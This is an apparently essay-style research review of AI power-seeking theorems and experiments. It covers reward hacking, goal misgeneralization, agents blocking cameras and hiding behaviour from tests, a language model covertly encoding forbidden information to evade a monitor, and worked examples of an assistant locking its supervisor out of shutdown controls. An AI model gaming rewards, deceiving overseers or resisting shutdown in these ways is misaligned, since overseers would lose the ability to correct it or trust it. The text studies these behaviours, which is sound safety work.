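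Krakovna and Kramar then put the trained agent in a new situation where it can either shut down or carry on. If it carries on, it can reach *n* states that it can keep returning to. If a goal fits the training and favors shutdown, swapping the value of the shutdown state with the value of any one of those *n* states produces a goal that favors carrying on. The new goal still fits the training, because neither state came up there. So at least *n* goals favor carrying on for each one that favors shutdown, and the share that avoids shutdown is at least *n*/(*n* + 1). With three such states, that is three quarters, as in the hub example.

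The proof assumes that the agent is equally likely to end up with any of the goals that fit its training. It also assumes that rewards are never negative, that the agent gives distant rewards enough weight, and that it can't return from the new situation to any situation it saw in training. The paper lists these assumptions as simplifications and calls for work that relaxes them.

Assuming both random goals and an entirely new situation makes training irrelevant to the choice. But a real critic extrapolates from what it has seen. An office assistant that has learned to stop when its supervisor asks may well stop when a stranger asks in a warehouse. It may also extrapolate badly, as the CoinRun agent did. The fraction *n*/(*n* + 1) measures how many goals the training data leave open, not how often a trained agent would resist.

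### Counting goals and predicting agents

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) objects to counting states. He imagines replacing the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states that the agent can never leave and where it does something harmless, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorems imply that most reward functions favor going there. Either that is true, and people can make agents safe by telling them about Dreamland, or a sensible agent would see that all those states are much alike and treat them as one. In the second case, we would also learn little about shutdown by counting states.

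The hub example supports him. If the agent values all three rooms beyond the hub equally, there are only two values to compare, and the agent prefers the hub half the time. The number of rooms matters only if the agent cares about the differences between them. Some agents would still have reason to avoid shutdown, though. An agent that wants paperclips gets none while it is off or counting sheep, so its goal gives it the same reason to avoid both, and we can see this without counting states.

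Thorstad's other main objection is that shuffling an agent's values doesn't show which values it could easily have had. For example, he values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. He would rob her if the two numbers were swapped, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have turned out that way. Adding blackmail and murder to his options increases the number of shuffled versions of him that commit crimes, but it hardly makes him more dangerous.

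The same holds for an agent at the two doors. Suppose the left room stands for shutting down on request, and in nine cases out of ten training makes the agent value that room most. The hub is then the best choice in at most one case in ten, however many rooms it leads to.

Thorstad and Byrnes's real disagreement is over how often training would succeed. Thorstad thinks a superintelligent agent wouldn't need anywhere near perfect moral learning or training data to conclude that shutting itself down is better than disempowering humanity. Byrnes would probably agree that the agent could learn that people think so. But in his example, the agent that watched Ahmed queue for ice cream learned what people wanted without coming to want it. Thorstad's argument requires training to produce agents that care about what they have learned, and the power-seeking theorems don't bear on whether it does.

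Training could also make power-seeking goals more likely than they would be if goals were drawn at random. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo et al., 2022) argues that an agent with a far-reaching goal of its own would behave well during training because it expects people to penalize anything else. This good behavior would earn reward, which would strengthen the goal. This argument is a better reason for concern than a count of possible goals, but it assumes the agent already has such a goal.

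The philosopher Christian Tarsney tries to defend what is right in the idea in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), which partly replies to Gallow and to an earlier version of Thorstad's paper. He considers agents that have random goals and maximize their expected score. He counts an agent as more powerful when it can bring about a wider range of outcomes, or of probabilities of outcomes. If one position offers everything that another does and something more, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose the first. If the first position widens the range in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose it and will even accept a small risk to reach it.

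Few real choices are like that, because most actions close off some possibilities while opening others. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by power could predict what random agents will choose. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. In one position, the agent can rule out any one of them, leaving the other three equally likely. In another, it can raise the chance of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving 1/6 for each of the others.

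| What the agent wants | Score if it rules out one outcome | Score if it favors one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| To avoid one terrible outcome (the others are worth 1) | 1 | 5/6 |
| To get one wonderful outcome (the others are worth 0) | 1/3 | 1/2 |

An agent that is easy to please prefers the first position, and one that is hard to please prefers the second. No single ranking of the two positions by power would predict both choices.

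Tarsney sees an important exception. The power to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty would be useful for nearly every goal. He expects most agents of the kind he models to be tempted to seek it, unless they already expect to do very well or would have to give up a lot to try. In a world of many rivals, where nobody can get close to such power, he thinks instrumental convergence may predict relatively little. So his result supports worries about a lone superintelligence more than worries about an office assistant.

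### Keeping one's present goals

The claim that agents will protect their goals holds up better than most of Bostrom's list. Gallow considers an agent that will later choose between *a* and *b*. It will certainly pick *a* if it changes its desires now, but it could pick either if it keeps them. There are three possible results: keeping its desires and getting *a*, keeping them and getting *b*, and changing them and getting *a*. If the values of these results are drawn independently from the same continuous distribution, each result is equally likely to be the best. Two of the three involve keeping its desires, so keeping them is best two times in three.

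Gallow expects this to carry over to many other decisions, but not all. He describes an agent that wants only to press the left of two buttons as often as possible. Pressing the left button makes it want only to press the right one, and pressing the right button makes it want only to press the left one again. The agent can best achieve its original goal by letting that goal change.

Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) go further in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, arguing that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. A planning agent might still protect them, because it scores imagined futures with its current critic, and a future in which it no longer works for what it now values will usually score badly. For this to happen, the agent must foresee the change and care about the period after it. For example, an assistant that only wants to make people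 smile today has no reason to protect its goals for next week.

An agent that resists changes to its goals would be hard to correct, which makes early mistakes in training more serious. But if an agent came to care about people, it would also have a reason to protect that concern from later training that might weaken it.

### From keeping options open to taking control

An agent that likes to keep its options open may still have no wish to take anything from anyone. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza. They all want mushrooms and green peppers, but if any one of them asked for something else, the rest would go along with it. Each friend therefore has absolute power over the pizza without reducing anyone else's. Agents have reason to fight over power when they want different things and won't give way.

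Turner and colleagues conjecture that agents that act perfectly and care about the distant future would tend to gather resources at the expense of others, but say they don't yet formally understand when seeking power takes it from other agents. Gallow doubts that getting rid of people would leave an agent with more choices, since other people force decisions on it that it wouldn't otherwise face. He also finds that an agent choosing among several acts is biased toward those with predictable results, and the results of an attack on humanity might be very unpredictable because so much would depend on how people responded.

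An agent that keeps its options open may still risk death. Gallow describes an agent that can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play a round of Russian roulette, after which it gets the same choice again if it survives. An agent with random desires will probably play, because more of its possible plans begin with playing. This result depends on giving death a random value like any other outcome, which is a strange assumption for an agent with a task to complete.

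If an agent's goals are known, it is better to work out what they imply. Suppose the office assistant wants smiles for years to come. Its future is worth 1 if it stays on and 0 if it doesn't, and there is a 10 percent chance that its supervisor will switch it off. Leaving the switch alone is then worth 0.9. The assistant could instead try to lock her out of the controls, which keeps it on if it works and gets it switched off if it fails. Trying is worthwhile only if the chance of success is above 90 percent, so the assistant has little reason to rebel against a supervisor who is usually content to leave it running.

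The calculation changes if control brings more than safety. If an assistant in control could arrange twice as many smiles, the attempt would be worth 2*q*, and the assistant would do better by trying whenever *q* was above 45 percent. A weak assistant might never have that good a chance, while a far more capable one could have both a better chance and more smiles to gain. Both versions of the assistant prefer to stay on, so a theorem about avoiding shutdown applies equally to each and can't be used to predict which of them will lock her out.

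An agent can also want to keep running without being ruthless. Turner and Tadepalli mention that people would want a mapmaking robot to keep itself running so that it could finish its maps. Thorstad says money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. Similarly, if the assistant cared about its supervisor, it would need a higher chance of success before it tried to lock her out.

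## Whether a capable planner must care only about outcomes

An assistant could care about its supervisor in two ways. It might want her to be well off in the end, or it might be unwilling to deceive her or take away her control over it, however good the outcome. If greater capability removes this unwillingness, capable planners will end up ruthless whatever their designers do. Otherwise, whether they end up ruthless depends largely on whether designers can instill it.

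In *Consequentialism & corrigibility* (2021), Byrnes illustrates the difference with a restaurant customer. The customer has an onion pizza and pays a cent to swap it for pineapple. He pays another cent to swap that for mushroom, then another to go back to pineapple, and keeps swapping. If he cares which pizza he ends up eating, he is wasting his money. But if he doesn't care about pizza and enjoys making the waiter run back and forth to the kitchen, he is buying cheap entertainment, and doing it well. What he wants happens during the meal, so his plate at the end wouldn't show how well he had done.

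### Scoring a plan on two things

Byrnes sketches an AI that makes paperclips and has both kinds of preference. It rates each plan on how well the plan fits the idea "there will ultimately be lots of paperclips" and how well it fits "the humans will remain in control," then picks the plan with the best combined rating. The paperclip rating depends only on how the world ends up, but the control rating can't, because an AI that only wanted humans to be in control eventually could take over now and hand power back later.

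Consider again the office assistant that could lock its supervisor out. Leaving the switch alone was worth 0.9, and an attempt with a chance *q* of success was worth 2*q*, because control would double the number of smiles. Now let the assistant take *d* points off any plan that removes her control. It will make the attempt only if

$$2q - d > 0.9$$

With *d* at 0.5, it needs a 70 percent chance of success before it tries, up from 45 percent. With *d* at 1.1 or more, it never tries. But if control would bring ten times as many smiles, it tries even with *d* at 1.1 once the chance of success is above 20 percent.

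In a weighted sum, a high enough rating on another criterion can always outweigh a low rating on human control. Byrnes leaves the rule for combining the ratings open, and a different rule could reject any plan that scores badly on human control, however good its outcome would be. Such a rule would need a sensible cutoff, since almost any ambitious plan has some small chance of weakening people's control.

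Either way, the assistant still wants smiles in the future, so it has reason to want money, computing power and its own survival. The second preference only rules out some ways of securing them. Safety researchers worry about the "nearest unblocked strategy," meaning the plan closest to the forbidden one that the rules allow. For example, instead of locking its supervisor out, the assistant might talk her into giving up the password. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Carlsmith accepts that this is a standard concern, but he still expects much of the safety that people get from shaping AI's motives to rest on something like virtue or duty. He argues that these motives needn't resemble human ones as long as they produce safe behavior in the dangerous situations the AI actually meets.

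Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI risk, has discussed a scheme that comes close to removing an AI's preferences about the future altogether. People would train the AI on how good each proposed step looks to them, and never on what happens after it carries the step out. Byrnes agrees that this would avoid rewarding real power grabs, but in *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision”* he expects it to make the AI much less capable. He compares the AI to an employee who believes, each time he writes an email, that the world will end just before he presses "send" and that his boss will then judge him on that email alone. The employee doesn't himself care whether anyone replies. Byrnes also doubts that the scheme would fully work, because predicting what a reviewer will like involves predicting what will succeed, and the AI could come to want some of those successes.

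So he expects a capable AI to have some preferences about the future, and his hope is to add others to them.

### Does coherence require a single score for outcomes?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has given the best-known argument that capable agents will look like maximizers. In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), he describes a hospital administrator, Robert, who has $100 million to spend and wants only to save as many lives as possible. If Robert pays $1 million for a liver transplant that saves one child but turns down a $100,000 dialysis machine that would save three people, he could have saved two more lives and had $900,000 more left by buying the machine instead. Leaving aside options too large for his budget, he can avoid all such mistakes only if his choices are consistent with a single price per life, even if he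 would be horrified to name one.

Yudkowsky extends this to anything an agent wants. If its trade-offs don't fit a consistent set of values, it could rearrange its choices and get more of one thing without losing any of another. He argues that when results are uncertain, the agent must also act as if it multiplied the value of each possible result by its probability and added up the products. Economists call this total *expected utility*. He accepts that perfect consistency usually takes too much computation. But a very capable AI's remaining mistakes might be too subtle for people to spot, so it would look consistent to us.

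The hospital argument starts by assuming that Robert cares only about lives saved. If he also minds breaking a promise to the child's parents, paying for the transplant may not be a mistake. Byrnes makes the same point with his example of a restaurant customer, and concludes that anyone who uses the argument to show that an AI will care only about outcomes has assumed the answer. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* explains, following the AI researcher Rohin Shah, that any behavior is consistent if the agent's values can cover the whole history of what happens. For example, an agent that twitches forever may value histories full of twitching. The usual mathematical models don't help either, because they assign a value to each final result and assume that these values govern the player's preferences, as *Consequentialism in dynamic games* (2025)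 points out.

In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley, writing as EJT, goes through the theorems that safety researchers cite and finds none showing that an agent must either maximize expected utility or risk choosing something worse by its own standards. The most famous, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, shows that an agent's preferences fit expected utility maximization exactly when they meet four conditions. It doesn't show that an agent loses anything by violating them.

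One of the four conditions is *completeness*. For any two options, the agent must prefer one or be exactly indifferent between them. Thornley describes someone who has no preference between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. If she were exactly indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make her prefer the egg. But she may well still have no preference, in which case she has what he calls a preferential gap.

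The standard argument against such gaps is that they let people take her money. She is willing to swap the egg and the dollar for the album, and then the album for the egg alone, which leaves her a dollar poorer. Thornley answers that she can follow a policy of never choosing anything she likes less than an option she has already turned down. After giving up the egg and the dollar, she would keep the album rather than swap it for the egg alone. If she knows which trades are coming and can plan for them, this policy protects her from every trap of this kind and never makes her act against a preference.

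Commenters objected that coherence theorems do exist and that Thornley had used an unreasonably strict definition. One added that an agent following Thornley's policy would look from outside as if it had complete preferences. Thornley replied that we can't tell from outside whether an agent is being exploited until we say what its preferences are about. Another commenter pointed out that an agent needs memory to keep track of the options it has refused, and that real opponents don't always allow a refusal, as when a wolf attacks a sheep.

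Thornley is right that no theorem shows that capable agents must maximize expected utility. But his argument doesn't show that training will produce agents with gaps in their preferences, or that such agents would care about anyone. Ruthlessness depends more on what an agent's preferences are about than on whether they are complete. An agent with complete preferences could still rank every plan that involves lying below every plan that doesn't.

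It isn't clear that Yudkowsky would disagree. Byrnes attributed to him the view that superintelligent AI will by default care only about outcomes, then added a note to *Foom & Doom 2* saying that a commenter thought he had misread Yudkowsky. The view is worth answering whoever holds it, and Byrnes considers three arguments that mixed preferences wouldn't last.

### Competition, reflection and training

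An AI that cares only about future paperclips will make more of them than one that also cares about leaving humans in control. If many AIs compete for the same resources, those with scruples might lose. Byrnes accepts that scruples are a handicap, and notes that any AI that wants people to flourish has the same handicap, since an AI without that wish could remove the oxygen from the atmosphere to stop its machines rusting. But he expects the competition to end soon, with a single superintelligence in charge, which would only need to be good enough to keep rivals from appearing. He is confident that an AI equal to a million very fast copies of the mathematician von Neumann, who didn't care only about outcomes, could do that. His answer depends heavily on the forecast that one AI will end up in charge. If many AIs of similar ability competed for decades, the handicap would matter much more.

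Competition might also take place inside one agent, with its desires about the future crowding out the rest as it thinks over what it wants. A commenter under *Foom and Doom 2* found this the closest of the three to an argument they believed. Byrnes thinks it is probably wrong, or at least overstated, though he is a bit uncertain. He says someone who sincerely wants to be a good friend will use all their intelligence to be a better one. People often picture an AI's scruples differently, as rules it obeys grudgingly while looking for loopholes. The paperclip AI would likewise rate poorly any plan to delete its wish to keep humans in control, because it would judge the plan by its current preferences. Byrnes admits that it might still delete the wish by accident.

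Byrnes returned to the problem in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), where he argues both sides. His pessimist imagines an AI that wants as much pleasure in the universe as possible but also wants to follow society's norms. It might never break a norm, yet slowly shift the norms until people accept a future they would now find horrible. His optimist replies that the part of the AI that respects norms can also look ahead, so it would notice the drift and object. The optimist adds that a very strong desire for pleasure would override everything else and a very weak one would do nothing, so some strength in between should work. Byrnes concludes that the danger is real but avoidable, and that nobody knows the right setting. Even if some balance works for a given agent, the lockout example shows how it can fail when the agent becomes more capable and has more to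 gain.

The remaining argument is that training favors whatever earns the most reward, and a scruple sometimes reduces reward. Byrnes takes this argument seriously for brain-like AGI because the usual reward functions are behaviorist, so they can't reward a scruple that makes no visible difference.

If the assistant that could show its camera a recorded smile has a 1 percent risk of detection, the trick brings an average reward of 0.89, compared with 0.80 for honest work. Suppose the assistant starts with a dislike of deception that lowers its critic's estimate for the trick to 0.59. The learning rule treats this dislike as a forecasting error of 0.30. If each use of the trick brings the average reward and the critic corrects a third of the remaining error each time, the estimate rises to 0.69, then 0.76, then just above 0.80, so the assistant prefers deception after three uses.

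But the critic gets the correction only if the agent uses the trick. A dislike that keeps the agent from trying it can therefore persist, even under a reward function that would otherwise remove it, just as someone who refuses to try an addictive drug never becomes addicted. Relying on this would be risky, because learning programs often try things at random, and because small deceptions that go unnoticed could raise the critic's estimate for larger ones. Byrnes looks for a remedy in reward functions that respond to the agent's thoughts, which could make the idea of deceiving someone unpleasant.

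### Asking the supervisor as she is now

In the 2010s, Paul Christiano proposed agents that do only what their supervisor would approve of. In *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics*, published in March 2026, Byrnes rejects the training methods Christiano developed for such agents but tries to save the idea. He builds on AI researcher Abram Demski's point that the timing of the approval matters a lot.

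An agent that wants its supervisor's future approval can get it by deceiving or brainwashing her. If the agent instead rates each plan by what she would think of it now, a plan to brainwash her gets a low score because it would appall her, even though she would be delighted with the result afterward.

Byrnes thinks some people already work like this. He imagines Alex, who greatly admires Hugh, a man who values honesty. Alex could impress Hugh by pretending to be honest. But as soon as Alex considers doing so, he imagines Hugh's disgust, so he is unlikely to go ahead. Byrnes attributes this to the pride people take in living up to what they admire, though Alex also has other motives that sometimes outweigh that pride.

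Demski identified two difficulties that an AI's designers would face. A planner considers far too many plans, perhaps trillions, for a real supervisor to inspect, so it needs a learned model to predict her opinion of them, and the model will sometimes be wrong. Relying on her opinion also limits the agent to what she understands. If the agent is trying to invent new technology and considers an idea she wouldn't understand, predicting her opinion doesn't help it judge the idea.

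A commenter asked what would correct the imagined supervisor once her judgments drifted away from what is good. Byrnes later described this kind of problem as a dilemma. If programmers keep updating the imagined supervisor from real people's reactions, the agent can learn what merely looks good to them. If they stop, her judgments go out of date as the agent learns new things and the world changes. He also came to think that an agent seeking a particular person's approval would probably learn to seem honest before it learned to be honest, because the person's immediate reaction depends on how honest the agent seems. He now prefers to aim for an AI that takes pride in finding out the truth and telling people, even when they don't want to hear it. He says he has no finished plan for either.

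### If mixed preferences are stable

If Byrnes is right that mixed preferences can last, some stronger versions of the case for ruthlessness fail. Someone who thinks intelligence itself wears away scruples should expect an AI to become ruthless even if its designers gave it real concern for people at the start. Byrnes doesn't expect that, which is one reason he is more hopeful than Yudkowsky about finding a solution.

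His own forecast is weakened much less. A scruple is part of the score that the planner uses to search for plans, and somebody still has to write a reward function that produces the right scruples. Approval-directed agents don't change this as long as nobody has built their imagined supervisor. The forecast covers only what happens without new techniques, so to refute it, a critic would need to show that ordinary training already produces a stable mixture, not just that one is possible.

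The mixture would also have to include the right things. The restaurant customer cares about what happens along the way, and may always do so, but he doesn't care about the waiter.

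## Experiments with reinforcement-learning and planning agents

Most agents trained purely by reward have operated in games and simulations with no one to care about, so experiments on them are weak evidence about callousness. They are better evidence about whether agents use means their designers never intended, and whether training gives them the goals their designers rewarded.

### Exploiting the score

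CoastRunners is a boat-racing video game in which players earn points by hitting targets along the course, not by getting ahead. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that the company trained with those points as its reward. The agent found a lagoon where it could keep circling and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, but it scored 20 percent more than human players on average.

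*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) describes an older case from a 1997 class at the University of Texas at Austin. The students wrote programs to play five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on an infinitely large board. One entry was an evolved neural network, meaning that a computer had varied many networks at random and bred from the ones that won. This network could choose squares extremely far away. When it did, the opposing programs expanded their copies of the board to include the square, ran out of memory and crashed, which forfeited the match.

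Byrnes uses this case to show how an innocent-sounding goal can lead to aggressive methods. But the networks didn't need to understand that their opponents could run out of memory. Some happened to name distant squares, and selection kept those networks because they won. So the case is good evidence about the strategies a search for high scores can find, but it reveals little about the player's goals.

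A program from the early 2010s comes closer to a planning agent, although it didn't have to learn a model. It played old Nintendo games by trying out button presses in a copy of the game and choosing the ones that led to the best outcome. For a score, it used numbers in the game's memory that had tended to rise while a person played. Placing a piece in Tetris earns a few points, so the program piled up pieces as fast as it could and never completed a line. Just before the next piece would have ended the game, it paused the game and left it that way.

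The same program sometimes made Mario jump into a pit. Its programmer thought this was because the score didn't count lives, so dying set Mario back only a little. In Bubble Bobble, the program wasted lives until it reached the last one. Then it played carefully, pausing when things looked bad until a good option came up. It protected its character only when dying would lower the score a lot, as the argument about instrumental goals predicts.

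These are all past cases, and researchers remember such cases because they are funny. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, had collected about 60, and Lehman and colleagues chose their 32 anecdotes from 90 submissions. Neither collection counts the agents that did what their designers wanted, so we can't use them to tell how often scores go wrong. Both probably miss many cases, since researchers tend to fix a faulty score without publishing it. Krakovna and colleagues expect the problem to get harder as learning programs improve, because a better program can find an intricate loophole that a worse one would miss.

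Designers can usually stop a system from exploiting loopholes, though it can take several attempts. Charles Ofria, who studies digital evolution, wanted to stop a population of self-copying programs from evolving to copy themselves faster. Whenever a program mutated, his system measured its copying speed in a separate test and deleted it if it was faster than its parent. Speeds rose anyway, because the programs had evolved to recognize the test's inputs and stop copying during the test. Ofria then made the test inputs look like the normal ones. The programs evolved to sometimes skip the tasks that sped up their copying, so some passed the test by luck and copied faster afterward. He finally succeeded by tracking how fast each line of descent copied itself in the normal environment.

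Ofria's programs had no foresight and no awareness of being tested, yet selection against visible speed was enough to produce hidden speed. This supports Byrnes's claim that penalties can teach an agent to avoid detection. It also shows the advantage human designers have had so far, since Ofria could change the rules as often as he liked and his programs could not anticipate the changes.

### Learning the wrong goal

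In CoinRun, the game in which an agent ran to the end of the level and ignored the coin, the reward was what the designers intended, with 10 points for the coin and nothing for anything else. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained the agent on 100,000 computer-generated levels for 200 million time steps, always with the coin at the far right. When they moved the coin, the agent still dodged enemies and obstacles skillfully on its way to the end of the level.

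When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in a random place in just 2 percent of the training levels, agents became much more likely to go for it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeats the experiment and finds that placing the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level during training is enough to make an agent find it anywhere in new levels. *CoinRun* (2023) describes an algorithm that keeps learning in the new levels and comes to pursue the coin without receiving any reward there.

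These remedies are encouraging, but the researchers knew which two goals the training had failed to distinguish and could easily build levels that separated them. Separating honesty from fear of getting caught is harder, because a programmer can't penalize lies that nobody detects.

Langosco and colleagues also tested whether the agent's critic valued the coin. They showed it 950 images from different stages of the levels, with and without a coin. The critic's value estimate was much higher at the end of a level, and the coin made no clear difference. They then replaced the wall at the end with one that the agent could walk through. The critic gave its highest estimate just before the wall, yet the agent ran through it all 114 times it got there. The actor had learned to go right, even past the position at the wall that the critic had learned to value.

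So an agent doesn't always pursue what its critic rates highly, at least if, like these agents, it has no world model and only reacts to the screen. A planning agent with this critic would probably stop at the wall, and it still wouldn't pursue the coin.

In another experiment by Langosco and colleagues, an agent in a maze earned reward for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. During training there were twice as many chests as keys, so it always made sense to pick up another key. The researchers then tested the agent in mazes with twice as many keys as chests. It went out of its way to collect every key before it opened the last chest, though half of them were useless. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of keys that showed how many it already had.

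This agent had come to want keys for themselves. A planner that wanted keys only for opening chests would have stopped once it had enough. The agent's hoarding is therefore evidence that training can turn a means into an end. It looks like resource gathering from outside, but it isn't evidence that agents with many different goals would all work out that keys are useful.

### Limiting how far ahead reward counts

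Many of the tricks that worry Byrnes take several steps, and the early steps bring reward only later. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) tested "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval," a training method that removes the incentive to prepare such tricks. It closely resembles the scheme Holden Karnofsky discussed, in which people judge each step by how good it looks and never by what happens afterward.

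Ordinary reinforcement learning strengthens an action according to all the reward that follows it. If we leave out discounting, it maximizes

$$r_i + r_{i+1} + \dots + r_T$$

where *r* is the reward at each step, from the current step *i* to the last step *T*. MONA maximizes only

$$r_i + a_i$$

where *a* is an overseer's forecast of how useful the current step will be later on. The foresight comes from the overseer, so the agent has no reason to prepare a trick whose use the overseer doesn't see.

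The simplest test, Camera Dropbox, uses a small grid. The agent gets 1 point for pushing a box into a hole and loses 0.01 points per step. A camera ends the game when it sees a box go into the hole, so the designers expect the agent to score only once. But if the agent first blocks the camera's view with a box, it can score twice. The game lasts at most 50 steps, so the total step penalty is at most 0.5 points. Two boxes therefore earn at least 1.5 points, while one box always earns less than 1.

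An agent that plans for total reward should block the camera. Under MONA, the step that blocks it incurs a 0.01 penalty and earns no extra approval, because blocking the camera doesn't help anyone who intends to deliver one box. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) took the results for neural-network agents from data the original team had released, then tried replacing the exact approval with a trained model's predictions.

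| Training method | Blocked the camera and scored twice | Did the task as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with exact approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with learned approval (best run) | 0.0% | 11.9% |

With learned approval, the agent was safe mainly because it did very little. Heath attributes this to too little training. His runs lasted at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, so they can't show whether a learned judge would still work against a well-trained agent.

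The other two experiments used a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash. In one, it wrote tests for a piece of code and then wrote the code, earning reward when the code passed. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, it wrote correct but trivial tests that poor code could pass. It earned more reward than the MONA agent, but its code did worse on a separate set of good tests.

In the other experiment, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decided using only the rewritten text. Farquhar and colleagues had invented the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while the applicant's finances predicted it 70 percent of the time. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality. The model trained in the ordinary way learned to signal nationality covertly through its tone. It described the same finances favorably for a Welsh applicant and doubtfully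 for an English one, and changing the nationality changed its decisions. The MONA agent did about as well as possible without knowing the nationality.

Reward taught the model to use the forbidden information, but its earlier training, rather than the monitor, may explain why it did so secretly. In one run, the team accidentally reversed the penalty, so the model would have gained by mentioning nationality, but it still conveyed the information only through its tone. The team thinks the model already tended to avoid the subject before this training began.

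MONA has limits that matter for more capable agents. It doesn't prevent tricks that take a single step, such as writing code that recognizes the test questions and prints the expected answers. An agent can also still gain by making its current step look better than it is. In the loan test, the hidden signals came back when the overseer based its approval on what happened after a fixed copy of the model finished the task. A further test, in which two agents bid against each other in auctions, was inconclusive. The team expected ordinary reinforcement learning to teach the agents to take turns winning at very low prices. The agents tried this but went back to bidding up to their limits, as they did under MONA. Farquhar and colleagues suspect a problem with the training setup, but the result also shows that agents don't always find the exploit that pays best.

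MONA is also relevant to Byrnes's claim that a capable AI must either imitate or search for outcomes it wants. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if approval correctly measures how well an expert would do from each new position, the agent will do at least as well as the expert. It can therefore go beyond imitation without learning from the long-term results of its actions. But they accept that the agent would rarely if ever find something like AlphaGo's "Move 37," a winning move in a 2016 game of Go that human experts initially thought was a blunder. Byrnes expects this kind of loss of capability to be large for an AI that is supposed to invent new things. The MONA agents did better at the real tasks because the ordinary agents had learned to exploit a bad score, and a company whose score seemed good enough might not accept the loss of capability.

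### Agents with learned world models

None of these agents learned a model of its world and planned with it, as brain-like AGI would. MuZero does, and it plays Go, chess and shogi at a superhuman level without being given the rules. But recent safety research on such agents has mostly been about accidents and attacks. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, discusses collisions and broken safety limits, and suggests that a world model can help an agent detect danger earlier. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) cites works including SafeDreamer, a method for safe reinforcement learning with a world model, and research on attacks that corrupt an agent by manipulating the futures it predicts.

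*Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (2026) describes a method in which people give feedback on what happens inside the agent's learned model of the world, so they can object to a dangerous plan before the agent carries it out. This could make training much safer, but it wouldn't by itself give the agent a reason to care about people, because the feedback still concerns what the agent does in the imagined world.

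Planning with a learned model also brings a new kind of error. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) calls a model exploitable if it ranks one way of behaving above another when the reverse is true in the real environment. The paper proves that this is essentially unavoidable when an agent can choose from a large range of behaviors, but it derives a planning horizon within which an agent can avoid a milder version of the problem.

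Searching over more plans can make a planner's errors worse. Suppose a planner compares 1,000 plans that would turn out equally well, and its estimate for each one is off by a random, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1 point. The planner picks the plan with the highest estimate, which is the one with the largest error in its favor, so on average the chosen plan will look about 3.2 points better than it is.

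Errors like this make an agent worse at getting what it wants. The office assistant that could double its smiles by locking out its supervisor needed a 45 percent chance of success before the attempt was worthwhile. If its model puts the chance at 50 percent when the true chance is 20 percent, the assistant will try too early and usually fail. People might then get a warning from a failed attempt, if it does little damage.

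### Power over people

Published experiments on whether agents with learned world models seek power over people are hard to find. A theoretical paper, *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025), argues that an agent with a built-in drive to explore and keep its options open will tend to seek power even when it doesn't need power for another goal, and that this could apply to an AI scientist motivated only by curiosity. This is a reason to test agents that have curiosity rewards, but the paper's argument doesn't establish how strong the tendency would be in practice.

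Tests that mention power often measure something else. According to *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), experimenters commonly test whether an AI evades human control or defeats people by illegitimate means. One of its examples is a language model that altered a chessboard to beat a stronger program. The model and the tic-tac-toe player that crashed its opponents both exploited a way to win, but neither gained anything it could use outside the game.

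The agent that blocks a camera comes closer, since it removes a check on its own behavior. So does an agent that Krakovna and colleagues describe. It was supposed to learn to grasp an object from human feedback, but it learned to hold its hand between the camera and the object, which made the person judging it think it had succeeded. This time a real person was involved, but the agent didn't need to know that people exist, only to find a position that earned good ratings.

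*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) introduced a set of small test worlds that deal with control more directly. They test whether an agent lets people interrupt it and whether it behaves well when its supervisor is absent. Each world has a measure of good behavior that the agent can't see. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) has since used the worlds to test language models. They are useful for catching unsafe behavior, but an agent can't be cruel to a supervisor that is just another feature of the grid.

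To better test the power-seeking theorems, researchers could train many agents in the same world with different rewards and give an overseer a switch that turns them off. If agents rewarded for moving boxes, mapping rooms and collecting coins all disabled the switch, even when they had to give up some reward to do so, a flaw in one particular reward would be an unlikely explanation. Testing for ruthlessness as well would require a world containing someone the agents could hurt, and training that gave the agents some chance of learning to care if they did.

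## Language models as a test of imitation against reinforcement

Language models learn first by imitation and then by reinforcement, so researchers can test the same model before and after reinforcement. Unlike an agent that pushes boxes around a grid, these models have also learned from a vast number of examples of how people treat each other.

The imitative learning happens in *pretraining*. Developers gather an enormous body of text, most of it by human writers, and cut it into tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given the start of a passage, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. A training program then adjusts the model to reduce

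$$L = -\log p(\text{actual next token} \mid \text{text so far})$$

which makes the token that really came next more probable the next time something similar appears. Suppose a passage begins "I found a wallet on the bus, so I", and in seven out of ten similar passages the writer handed the wallet in. A well-trained model will give continuations of that kind a total probability of about 70 percent.

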